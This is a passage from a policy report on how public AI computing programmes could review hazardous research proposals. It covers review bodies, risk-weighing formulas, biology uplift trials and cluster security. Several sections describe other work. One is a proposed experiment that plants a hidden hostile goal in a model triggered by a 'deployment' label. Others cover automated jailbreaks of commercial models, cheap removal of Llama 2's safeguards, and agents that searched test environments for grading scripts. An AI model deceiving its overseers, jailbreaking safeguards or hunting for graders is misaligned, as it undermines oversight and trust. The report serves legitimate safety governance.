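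The third branch has an obvious weakness. According to NSF slides, a proposal reaches the review team only if it belongs to a relevant program or matches a keyword. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former head of the White House science office, predicted that applicants would word their proposals to avoid triggering the process, and that worrying features might then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. A direct question is harder to avoid. An applicant can get around a keyword by calling a deceptive model "strategically inconsistent," but would have to lie to answer no when asked whether the team will train a model to deceive.

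TRUST also shows why an allocator should review only a minority of projects closely. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds over 11,000, and Keiser said her office was "very nervous" about examining them all case by case. NSF also advised Congress against publishing a list of sensitive research areas, because JASON, an independent group of scientists, had advised that a list could restrict researchers too much in some fields and miss less obvious risks in others.

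### Review by universities

Germany assigns this review mainly to universities and research institutes. At least 122 committees, or bodies with the same role, advise more than 300 institutions on research that someone could misuse to harm people, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. The DFG and the Leopoldina support the committees through a joint body but leave individual cases to each institution.

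The committees have seen few cases. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert count at least 124 between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee in eight years. The true number is higher, since only half of the institutions' contacts answered the latest survey. Committees gave nine of the 124 projects a clearly negative opinion. In 2022 and 2023, 11 committees considered at least 30 projects. They cleared at least seven without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised against two entirely. Those two were an arms project and a collaboration with Chinese partners known to work with their country's military. One committee wanted to see risky results from experiments on potential pandemic pathogens before the team published them.

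Only two of the projects were recorded as computer science, although half of the survey entries gave no field. The caseload suggests that very few AI researchers consult these committees. Many may not know the committees exist, since contacts estimated their committee's visibility within the institution at less than 50 percent on average. With so few cases, a typical committee also gets almost no practice. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert warn that institutions often have no way to keep the expertise they gain from a case. Fifteen Bavarian universities avoid part of this problem by sharing one committee.

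The DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide for committees on the ethics of security-relevant research, includes model rules from December 2025. A committee should have at least five members from different disciplines, including a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology. Researchers should apply before they start potentially sensitive work, but the committee can also open a case on its own if it hears of a project. Its opinion goes to the researchers and the head of the institution, and the researchers do not have to follow it.

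According to the guide, governments increasingly want the committees to judge foreign influence and military uses, which can require knowledge of security policy or of a particular country that many committees don't have. Germany's science council has proposed a national platform to advise them. An AI allocator would have the same problem with questions about weapons or computer attacks, which few universities could answer alone.

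### Dividing the work

An allocator could leave hazard review to the applicant's university, run its own panel, or send proposals to a national specialist body. The obvious candidates for the specialist body are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Neither has a role in the published review procedures of NAIRR or AIRR's Gateway route.

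| | Applicant's university | Allocator's own panel | National specialist body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the team, but rarely has specialists in both AI and misuse | Can recruit specialists and would see a steady flow of cases | Strongest on dangerous AI capabilities; may know less about unusual scientific fields |
| Security clearance | Few reviewers have it | Could arrange it for a few members or advisers | Most likely to have cleared staff |
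| Consistency | Likely to vary between hundreds of institutions | Good within one program | Good across programs |
| Independence | Employs the applicant and benefits from the award | Wants a busy machine, but doesn't employ the applicant | Separate from both, but may have interests of its own in the research |
| Capacity | Many committees with little practice | Manageable if a trigger screens out most projects | Enough for hard cases; routine ones would compete with its other work |

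The allocator's panel is the best choice for most decisions. The main doubt is whether it could handle the caseload. NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two years and eight months, or about 340 a year. If reviewers flagged one in eight, ten times the rate at which EU experts flagged misuse, the panel would see about 42 projects a year. Stanford's panel handled 41 in its first year. It had 15 members and two readers for each proposal, so each member read five or six. NAIRR may grow, and its cases would be harder because the trigger would have removed the easy ones. But a part-time panel with a few paid staff could easily handle this many projects.

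That estimate assumes the panel sees only projects that have passed merit review. Stanford HAI suggested a simpler arrangement to NSF, adding one or two people with suitable expertise to the existing merit panels. This would probably take less time than creating a separate process. It would suit routine cases but scatter the hazardous proposals among many panels, and no reviewer would see enough of them to become good at assessing them. A better version for NAIRR would be a small standing group whose members join the matching committee when it discusses a flagged project. The group could sit within an ethics board like the one NAIRR's task force recommended.

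The university should keep the parts of the review that depend on local knowledge. It can confirm who belongs to the team, whether the lead researcher has time to supervise a doctoral student, and whether anyone plans laboratory work. It can also discipline its staff. But it should not have the final say, because it has too direct an interest in winning the award, and a small university might have no experience reviewing hazardous AI projects.

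The national body would be most useful in the few cases where the panel can't judge the danger. For example, a team might want to publish a test of whether AI agents can attack a particular kind of industrial control system, and only people with access to classified information might know how many such systems are vulnerable. But a cleared adviser may have to recommend against a project without explaining why, which leaves the researchers unable to correct a mistake or redesign the work. The allocator should therefore ask for as much of the reasoning as the adviser can release, and make the decision itself.

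According to Keiser, there was "real concern" within NSF about bringing outsiders into proposal review. Some AI researchers would have a specific reason to worry if the outside adviser came from a government body that tests AI. Their project might aim to show that the body's own tests are unreliable, or that a company cooperating with it has a weak product. Applicants should be able to object to a particular adviser. NAIRR would also need to change its confidentiality agreement so that it could refer proposals to outside advisers.

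A project should have one lead reviewer. Keiser warned that several funders could impose different plans on the same researcher, and a hazardous AI project could easily face conditions from a university, a grant agency and an allocator. She also feared that a common approach could fall to the "lowest common denominator." An allocator can avoid both problems by accepting another body's findings of fact and adding conditions only where its machine creates a new risk.

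### What review would cost in time

The German rules allow two weeks for a first check by the committee's chair and four more for a full review. Before those rules, committees reported taking between one week and three months. The US biosecurity policy of July 2026 gives its review body up to 90 days, the maximum length of a NAIRR Start-Up project.

A six-week review would just fit NAIRR's normal timetable if it ran alongside peer review, since a team that applies on 15 March should hear by the end of April, 46 days later. But the panel would then waste time on full reviews of proposals that fail on merit. It could instead do the two-week check during peer review and start a full review only if the project is likely to be awarded computing time. Most flagged projects would then not be delayed, and the rest would be delayed by about a month.

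AIRR's Gateway route leaves less time for review because UKRI makes awards every two weeks. The first check would fit into one round, but a full review would make an applicant miss two more. Successful applicants have only three months to use their computing hours, so that period should start after the hazard review ends.

A month's delay matters more in AI than in many fields. By the time a red team gets permission to test a model's safeguards, the developer may have released a new version. A student with one summer for a project could lose a third of that time. But academics already wait for merit review, and they can do much of the preparation for a project, such as writing code, while they wait.

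There is little evidence on how many working hours a review takes. One Stanford researcher described a team sitting down for two hours to imagine bad uses of its technology. No interviewee thought the one-page statement should be shorter, but nearly all said that limited time would keep them from taking part in a more demanding process. Stanford, NSF and the German committees do not appear to have published figures on reviewers' hours or costs. HAI still requires the review. According to Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025), proposals were due on 15 September and HAI planned to announce the results by late November, but it notified applicants on 10 December. The 86 days from deadline to notification also included scientific review, so the ethics panel may not have caused any of the delay.

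### Researchers who stay away or go elsewhere

Hazard review could discourage the people whose work most needs a public machine. Safety researchers would have to answer yes to several of the six questions. If a yes leads to weeks of follow-up, a doctoral student may choose a topic that raises fewer concerns. No one seems to have measured how often this happens. Stanford found that everyone it surveyed would apply again, but this is weak evidence that review doesn't discourage people, because the survey reached only researchers who had chosen to apply and whose proposals had already passed merit review.

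An allocator could learn more about whether hazard review discourages safety proposals by tracking how many it receives before and after introducing the review, and by asking researchers who start an application but never submit it why they stopped. If the number of proposals fell sharply, the allocator would need to simplify the process.

Refused applicants can also go elsewhere, and Keiser gave this as a reason for NSF to reduce risks instead of declining proposals. If a commercial cloud charged $3 per GPU-hour, a retraining run of 40 GPU-hours would cost $120, while a million GPU-hours would cost $3 million. Refusal is therefore a serious obstacle only for large academic projects.

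Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for money elsewhere. For the same reason, a refusal gives the public only limited protection. If more funders and allocators adopted similar reviews, that protection would improve, but the threat to academic freedom would grow.

Small projects are still worth reviewing, because most researchers who build something hazardous mean no harm and would welcome advice on handling it. The allocator should make applying more attractive than renting a commercial machine by offering free machine time, secure storage and a quick answer. It should refuse a small project only if it would not want its staff or equipment involved under any conditions. When it refuses one, it should tell the applicant's university, which still has authority over the researcher if the work moves to a rented machine.

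### Making review faster and fairer

A fast route for easy cases would reduce delay the most. The German model rules let a committee authorize its chair and two other members to clear a low-risk project without a full meeting if all three agree. If one objects, the project goes to full review. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that initial screening by staff or junior researchers could roughly halve the number of proposals that reach Stanford's faculty panel. An allocator could combine these ideas by having a staff member prepare each flagged case and three panelists decide it by email. A simple case should take the panelists a day or two.

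Deadlines help only if the program has a rule for cases the panel doesn't decide in time. A late case could pass to a named senior official, who would have a week to decide. Automatic approval would be dangerous, since the hardest cases are the most likely to run late, and automatic refusal would punish the applicant for the panel's slowness. While waiting for a decision, the team could start on any part of the project that raises no concern. A red team, for instance, could repeat published attacks while the panel considers its plan to develop new ones.

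Several Stanford researchers asked for examples of good statements and a list of past problems. The organizers added the most common issues to their second-year instructions, and already gave panelists past proposals with the panel's responses. An allocator should keep a similar file of precedents, recording what each team proposed, what the panel decided and why. Applicants could read short anonymous versions and use them to design their projects. The allocator would need to protect the full file, because a detailed account of why a project was dangerous could help someone copy it.

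Once the file contains enough similar cases, the panel can turn them into pre-approved protocols. One protocol might cover small open-weight models with a harmless planted fault, provided the team keeps every copy on the host facility's storage and asks before releasing anything. A team that accepted the protocol could start as soon as it was awarded computing hours, and the panel would check a sample of these projects later. Laboratories that do this work regularly would benefit most, since they would not have to justify every run. No public computing program appears to have tried this, so the first protocols should be narrow and expire after a year, when the panel can judge whether the models they cover have become more dangerous.

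Applicants also need a way to challenge a decision. Under the German rules, researchers can respond to the relevant facts, read the expert opinions with the names removed, and submit their own expert report. The committee must give reasons for any negative or conditional opinion and attach any dissenting views. The rules provide no appeal to a separate body, which is understandable because researchers are free to ignore the committee's opinion. An allocator's refusal would be binding, so the allocator should offer an appeal. Two or three people who took no part in the first decision, perhaps borrowed from another country's program, could hear it. A three-week limit would keep appeals from becoming another source of delay.

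Five of the Stanford interviewees wanted the panel to reject a project only after giving the team a chance to improve it. Others, mostly engineers, were more reluctant to let the panel reject projects, and one feared that funders would eventually combine scientific merit and social benefit into a single score. That fear has some basis, because HAI's 2025 call lists the ethics panel's recommendation among its selection criteria. An allocator can prevent this by letting every project the panel clears, with or without conditions, compete for machine time on the same terms as any other.

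## Weighing the hazard against the benefit

A panel with a flagged proposal in front of it has to compare dangers as different as a leaked jailbreak prompt and a biological model that might contribute to a pandemic. Multiplying four rough estimates puts both on one scale:

added harm ≈ chance of escape × chance of misuse after escape × damage × share not already available

The result is an expected value, which averages the damage over everything that might happen, including the far likelier case in which nothing does.

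### The four estimates

The chance of escape is the chance that an artifact leaves the approved project through theft, a leak or deliberate release. It is 1 if the team plans to publish the artifact. Otherwise it depends mostly on how many people can copy the artifact and how well the host facility protects it. Allocators do not appear to publish records of stolen or leaked research models, so a panel has to estimate the chance from the controls in place.

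For an escaped artifact to be misused, someone must find it, want to do harm with it and succeed. The likelihood of this is often the hardest estimate to make, because researchers can't survey people who plan such attacks, and experiments can test only whether a willing volunteer could succeed.

Damage can range from an offensive chatbot reply to millions of deaths. An average over such a wide range depends almost entirely on the rare worst cases, so the panel should write down which case it has in mind.

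The last factor is the share of that harm a malicious person could not cause with what is already public. One way to estimate it is to compare periods of time. Suppose an artifact would be useful to criminals for five years, but somebody will publish an equivalent in four months. If criminals attempt misuse at a steady rate, the artifact adds 4 of the 60 months' harm, or about 7 percent.

Most projects produce several artifacts, and reviewers need to estimate the hazard of each one separately. A method described in a paper has an escape probability of 1, even if the model is kept secure. If an agent can act during the run, reviewers also need a separate estimate for that risk, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by the damage it would cause.

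Multiplying the four estimates also multiplies their errors. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, when all the errors are in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is closer to a factor of 3², or nine. A panel should therefore work in powers of ten and not argue over whether a risk is 2 or 3 percent. Two members could also make their estimates separately before the meeting. If they differ only on the chance of misuse, the panel knows what kind of expert to call.

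### Deceptive models

The case for building faulty models on purpose comes largely from *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic. At the time, they wrote, there was hardly any strong evidence about AI systems that deceive the people who train them. A system that was good at deception would hide it, so they proposed deliberately making models deceptive and studying those. Researchers could then learn what causes the deception, test whether safety training removes it, and give companies and governments stronger evidence than philosophical arguments.

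In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, then train it to give helpful and harmless answers. They label every training conversation as training. Afterwards they change the label to deployment and see whether the model returns to the hostile goal. The model also writes its reasoning on a private scratchpad, which the researchers can read but don't use in training.

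When researchers train a model to deceive, the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, but deception that appears in normal training, or despite efforts to prevent it, is evidence that it could happen in a commercial product. *Three types of model organism* makes a similar distinction between natural model organisms, which result from a plausible change to training, and constructed ones, which researchers optimize directly for the trait they fear. The post compares the constructed kind to gain-of-function research. This comparison is useful to a reviewer because a constructed model can have the most hazardous trait while providing the weakest evidence about the real world.

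The Anthropic researchers considered the objection that models were not yet capable of serious deception, and replied that the preparation would let others repeat the experiments as soon as better models arrived. They recognized that a model that was already deceptive might behave well to avoid detection, but they expected clumsy deceivers to appear before skilled ones. They conceded more to the objection that a planted fault may work differently from one that arises by itself, so a cure for one might not cure the other. Their answer was to plant faults in many ways and look for findings that held across all of them.

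The most important objection for an allocator is that a model organism could do real harm. The researchers replied that the models of 2023 were too weak, that retraining an existing model adds little ability, and that an unreleased model could hurt people only by influencing its makers or breaking out of its data center. The first point no longer holds. According to *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. A university team could now plant deception in a model that is also good at hacking. The researchers also advised using the smallest model that shows the failure, and that advice has held up better.

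Experiments in 2025 showed that a small amount of retraining can make a model behave badly. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters did so about 5 percent of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. This suggests that the models learned something about intent and not just a habit of writing bad code.

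Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They reached misalignment rates of up to 40 percent and produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Some of the increase may be because their training data resembled the test questions more closely, since both consisted of ordinary English advice.

Training data can be hazardous even when it looks harmless. In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Evans described adding 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favorite soup and composer, to a model's training data. The model linked the facts to Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, although the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit. A hazard panel therefore can't rely on reading a team's dataset. It should ask the team to describe how it expects the trained model to behave and to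 report anything unexpected.

These results make proposal A, the deceptive model with 8 billion parameters, look fairly safe. A thief would gain little, because published experiments already show how to make a model misbehave, and the retraining takes a third of a GPU-hour, which costs about a dollar. A small chatbot's lies also do damage only when someone relies on them. The most likely accident is that someone uploads the model under a harmless-sounding name and other people build products on it. The panel could clear proposal A quickly if the team labeled its files and kept them off public sites.

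Scale affects this weighing mainly by increasing the potential damage. People give a more capable model more important work, and its deceptions are harder to notice. A large model that hid flaws in the code it wrote could do far more harm than a small one that gave bad advice about skydiving.

A deceptive agent with internet access can cause harm while pursuing its planted goal even if nobody misuses it, so the panel can no longer rely on misuse being unlikely. Agents also do things nobody told them to do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer of open-weight models, describes several models that searched their test environment for grading scripts or expected answers during a biology exercise, though none found anything useful. The panel should still assume that an agent trained to deceive will explore whatever it can reach.

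### Attacks on commercial safeguards

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, built a free cluster for safety researchers that worked much like a small public allocator. According to its *CAIS Compute Cluster*, the cluster's 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, supported more than 150 researchers and about 100 papers. At full use, the cluster would supply about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, less than 2 percent of Isambard-AI's capacity.

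In 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used this cluster to show that a program could automatically find ways around the safeguards on GPT-4 and other AI systems. They developed the attacks on open models, whose parameters they could examine, and found that many also worked on commercial systems whose parameters were secret. With modest academic computing, these outside researchers showed companies and the public that some of the most widely used AI products shared a weakness, and that a system could refuse a harmful request and still be insecure.

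Based on the four estimates, this was a reasonable risk at the time. The team published its work, so the chance of escape was 1, and anyone with an account could try the attacks. But a jailbreak can do only as much damage as the underlying model allows, and the models of 2023 could give only limited help with serious crimes. The Center for AI Safety offers no estimate of how much misuse followed, so the balance of harm and benefit is a matter of judgment. Research on the same attack against a 2026 system would need more care, because the model can do much more.

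Attacks on open-weight models add less hazard, because removing the models' safeguards altogether is already cheap. Another project on the cluster retrained Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars and cut its refusal rate for harmful instructions to below 1 percent.

Proposal C, the automated red-teaming project, would attack an open-weight model, so its added harm depends mainly on whether the attacks also work on other models. If the team tests them only on the model it downloaded, the panel can treat the share not already available as close to zero. If the team also tests them on commercial products, as the 2023 researchers did, that share could be large until the companies fix the flaw. The panel needs to ask the team whether it plans to do so.

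### Trials of AI help in biology

Biology has the best experimental evidence, because researchers have run controlled trials of whether AI helps beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the others the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without instructors or written protocols on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block some requests, were off.

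In the AI group, 5.2 percent of participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

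The trial was too small for such a difficult test. So few participants succeeded that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to find materials or combine the steps into one project, so their results are weak evidence of whether a beginner could do everything alone.

The forecasts for the trial show how wrong a panel's guesses at such figures could be. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts put completion of the core tasks at 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. The forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, even though the experiment was well defined and due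 to finish within months.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, challenged the common reading of the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Their team, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But 31 of the 60 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

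In the trial, the AI models often gave bad advice on a step done entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might show a larger effect. The 41 percent figure could overstate the participants' laboratory skills, though, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench.

AI helped much more when the whole task could be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. Almost 90 percent of the people with AI gave no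 sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

That trial has weaknesses too. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between using AI and working without it, and everyone knew which condition they were in. On one long virology task, AI made no significant difference. The organizers had given both groups the key scientific paper for that task, which suggests that much of the AI's usual help comes from finding the right source.

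Smaller trials have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence that AI helped, and the other found a trend in favor of AI that was too weak to rely on. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found that AI's effect on the cell-growing task did not differ significantly with participants' earlier experience of biology. However, they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so the comparison covered a narrow range.

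For a proposal like the virology team's, these trials support estimating a low chance of misuse by an untrained person in 2025, but it isn't safe to assume the same for 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. It calls for a new trial every six months and for pilot studies with experts. Until those exist, a panel should use a wide range for the chance of misuse, and a higher figure for people with some training.

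### Specialized biological models

No comparable trial appears to have measured whether models trained on genetic or protein data help people do harm. The available evidence concerns what the models can do, and it is mixed.

The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026), an article in a student newspaper at Imperial College London, reports that researchers at the Arc Institute used the model to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They built the most promising designs, and the resulting viruses multiplied. This was far easier than designing a new human virus would be, because the virus has only 11 genes and has long been widely used in laboratories. Still, the result weakens the argument that designs on a computer are only hypotheses.

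*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that large biological models still have difficulty with cases unlike their training data, particularly with predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Specialized tools still outperform them on specific tasks. A panel should therefore not assume that the largest model is the most dangerous. A small model trained on laboratory measurements of one virus family could be more useful to an attacker than a much larger general one.

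Connecting a model to other tools can also make it more capable. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) tested a biomedical language model alone and then as an agent that could search and plan. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge rose from 74.6 to 78.5 percent. The gain is small, and such a test is a poor substitute for a real task. But two biomedical agents also gave structured, workflow-like answers to sensitive requests that ordinary chatbots mostly refused. Reviewers should ask what a team will connect its model to, as well as what it will train the model on.

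### What people can already download

The strongest argument for a light review is that open-weight models have made most academic artifacts redundant. Criminals have little reason to steal a doctoral student's model when they can download one nearly as good as the best commercial model.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is small. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The real gap may be somewhat larger. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose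 questions developers can't prepare for.

Scores on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, show how much capability is already available. The first and third rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from Reflection AI. They may have used different releases of the test, so small differences between their scores mean little.

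| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 10% |
| Expert biologists, on questions in their own fields | About 31% |
| Novices with the language models of 2025 | 41% |
| Thirteen open-weight models in 2026, with no human help | 48% to 61% |

The virology team would retrain one of these models to make it better at virology. If the retrained model scored 63 percent, it would add little to what anyone can download. But a single test can hide real differences. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test items no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult items thought most relevant to real risks. The team should compare its model with public ones on those difficult items.

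Companies already use this reasoning to justify releases. Reflection AI published its Beam model after judging that it added no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. Part of its evidence was a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Those using Beam averaged 0.4 points and those using an older Kimi model averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. No group worked with only the internet. The trial could therefore suggest that Beam was no more dangerous than a rival, but it could not show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone.

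Comparing an artifact only with its latest rival also misses the risk that accumulates across releases. If each new model raises the risk by 5 percent, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases in a row raise the risk by 63 percent. An allocator should compare an artifact with a fixed starting point, such as what was public two years earlier, as well as with the newest public release.

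The argument from redundancy is much weaker for specialized biological models. The three-to-seven-month figures describe general language models and hacking, where many companies compete to publish. Few groups train models on how human viruses spread or escape immunity, and some of the laboratory measurements they would need are not public. Leaving out such data made existing models worse at virology, so a model trained on it could have abilities that no downloadable model has. Nobody has measured how long such a lead would last.

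Even here the share is not 100 percent. Anyone can download Evo 2, and researchers who retrained it on human viruses recovered some of the missing ability with relatively little computing. A panel should therefore ask the team to compare its planned model with the best public model after similar retraining, because a capable attacker would use the retrained version.

### Safer ways to answer the question

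The panel needs to estimate the benefit the same way it estimates the harm. A project's expected benefit is roughly the value of the answer, times the chance that the project will find it, times the share of that value that no safer project could provide. A panel can begin by asking who would act on the result. The virology team has a good answer, since developers could use its findings to decide what to leave out of their training data, while a team that only wants to show again that a model can deceive has a weaker one.

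A smaller model is often enough. Turner and colleagues studied broad misalignment in models with 0.5 billion parameters, which few people would want to steal. But Betley and colleagues found the effect about four times as often in GPT-4o as in an open model with 32 billion parameters, so studying only the smaller model would have underestimated it. A team can start with a small model and request a larger one only if the effect grows with size or the small model can't do the task.

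Some teams can avoid building a faulty model. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* looked for combinations of existing models and tasks that were likely to prompt dangerous reasoning, to test whether a detector would notice it. This approach leaves behind a set of test situations, which is usually much less useful to a criminal than a model trained to deceive.

Harmless proxies work well in biology. Hong and colleagues had participants produce adeno-associated virus, which is widely used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The Arc Institute team tested genome design on a virus that infects only bacteria. Both teams learned something about a dangerous skill without handling a dangerous pathogen. A proxy can still mislead. In the trials, AI raised novices' scores several times over on on-screen tasks but made little difference to their laboratory work. A team that proposes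 a proxy should explain why it would give the same answer as the real task.

Existing models may also be enough. The virology team could begin, at no added risk, by comparing published models whose developers left out different amounts of virology data. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison might not isolate the effect of the missing data. If it didn't, the team would have a much stronger argument for training its own models.

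### A decision on proposal B

Suppose the team behind proposal B, the biological model that needs 300,000 GPU-hours, tells the panel that its data includes viruses that infect people and that it hopes to publish the finished model. The panel compares three options. The team could publish the full model, keep it at the host facility and share it only with approved researchers, or leave all viruses that infect people or animals out of the data and publish the resulting model.

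Every number below is illustrative. The damage figure assumes a severe pandemic. The share of 0.3 for the full model assumes that criminals could use it for 60 months and that an equivalent would become public after 18 months. The smaller model gets a share of 0.03 instead of zero because somebody could retrain it on virus data. The benefits are net of computing costs, which are about $900,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

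| | Publish the full model | Keep the full model at the host | Leave out the viruses and publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Chance of misuse after escape | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Damage | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Share not already available | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Added harm | $3 million | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Benefit | $8 million | $6 million | $3 million |
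| Benefit minus harm | $5 million | $5.9 million | $2.7 million |

Keeping the model at the host has a slight advantage under these estimates. The panel can check how reliable that result is by changing one estimate at a time.

| Change | Publish the full model | Keep the full model at the host | Leave out the viruses and publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse ten times as likely, or damage ten times as great | −$22 million | $5.4 million | $0 |
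| Misuse ten times less likely, or damage ten times smaller | $7.7 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Escape from the host ten times as likely | $5 million | $5.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Share for the full model 0.1 instead of 0.3 | $7 million | $6 million | $2.7 million |

The decision to let the team train the model is fairly robust to errors in the estimates. The expected harm from keeping the model at the host would have to be 100 times the first estimate to cancel the benefit, as it would be if escape and misuse were each ten times as likely as the panel thought. The decision to publish is far less robust, because publishing is the best option under some reasonable estimates and a disaster under others.

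The panel can do little to narrow its estimates of misuse or damage, but it can learn more about the share. Publishing becomes the better choice when the share falls below about 0.2, which corresponds to an equivalent model becoming public within roughly 12 months. The team can help estimate the share by testing its finished model against the best public ones. If the model is only slightly better than a retrained Evo 2, there is little reason to withhold it.

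The value of the virus data could also change the result. In the table, leaving it out removes most of the benefit, which might be true if the goal were better vaccines. If the team mainly wanted to study crops or human genes, the smaller model might be worth nearly as much as the full one, and it would be the best option if it were worth more than about $6.2 million. The team could check how much the virus data matters by using 3,000 GPU-hours, 1 percent of its request, to train small models with and without it.

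The panel should therefore approve proposal B in stages. The team would run the small comparison first and drop the virus data if it made little difference. Otherwise, the team could train the full model and keep it at the host facility, and the panel would decide whether to release it after seeing the test results. Waiting would delay some of the benefit by a few months, but nobody can take back a model once it has been published.

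## Conditions for running the work safely

The plan to keep proposal B's biological model at the host facility was based on a 2 percent chance that the model would escape. Whether that figure is realistic depends on how the facility runs its cluster, and most facilities run their clusters to make sharing easy.

### How a shared cluster works

A user connects over the internet to a login computer and submits a job, such as a script to run on four graphics processors for six hours. A program called a scheduler queues the job and starts it when enough processors are free. The job reads its data from, and writes its results to, a storage system shared by every project on the machine. File permissions keep one team's work apart from another's, but users can usually change them. A student trying to share a folder with a colleague in another group may accidentally open it to every account on the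 cluster. On many clusters, jobs can also reach the internet, because researchers need to download software and data.

This works well for open science. A team that plans to publish its model of crop yields loses little if a stranger reads the files early. But a single wrong permission could let someone copy a hazardous model, and the team might never find out.

Isambard-AI's users must secure their own accounts and files, including any OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, which is the most sensitive category the terms allow. But that label is for government information, and nobody routinely assigns it to a newly trained university model. The virology team could in good faith treat its model as unclassified and leave it in an ordinary folder. The University of Bristol keeps no backups of users' data, which helps slightly with hazardous work because there are fewer forgotten copies to find.

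RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could protect their models' weights (their trained parameters). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model unmonitored. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked and could not be taken back. It assumed that leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes theft easier to notice.

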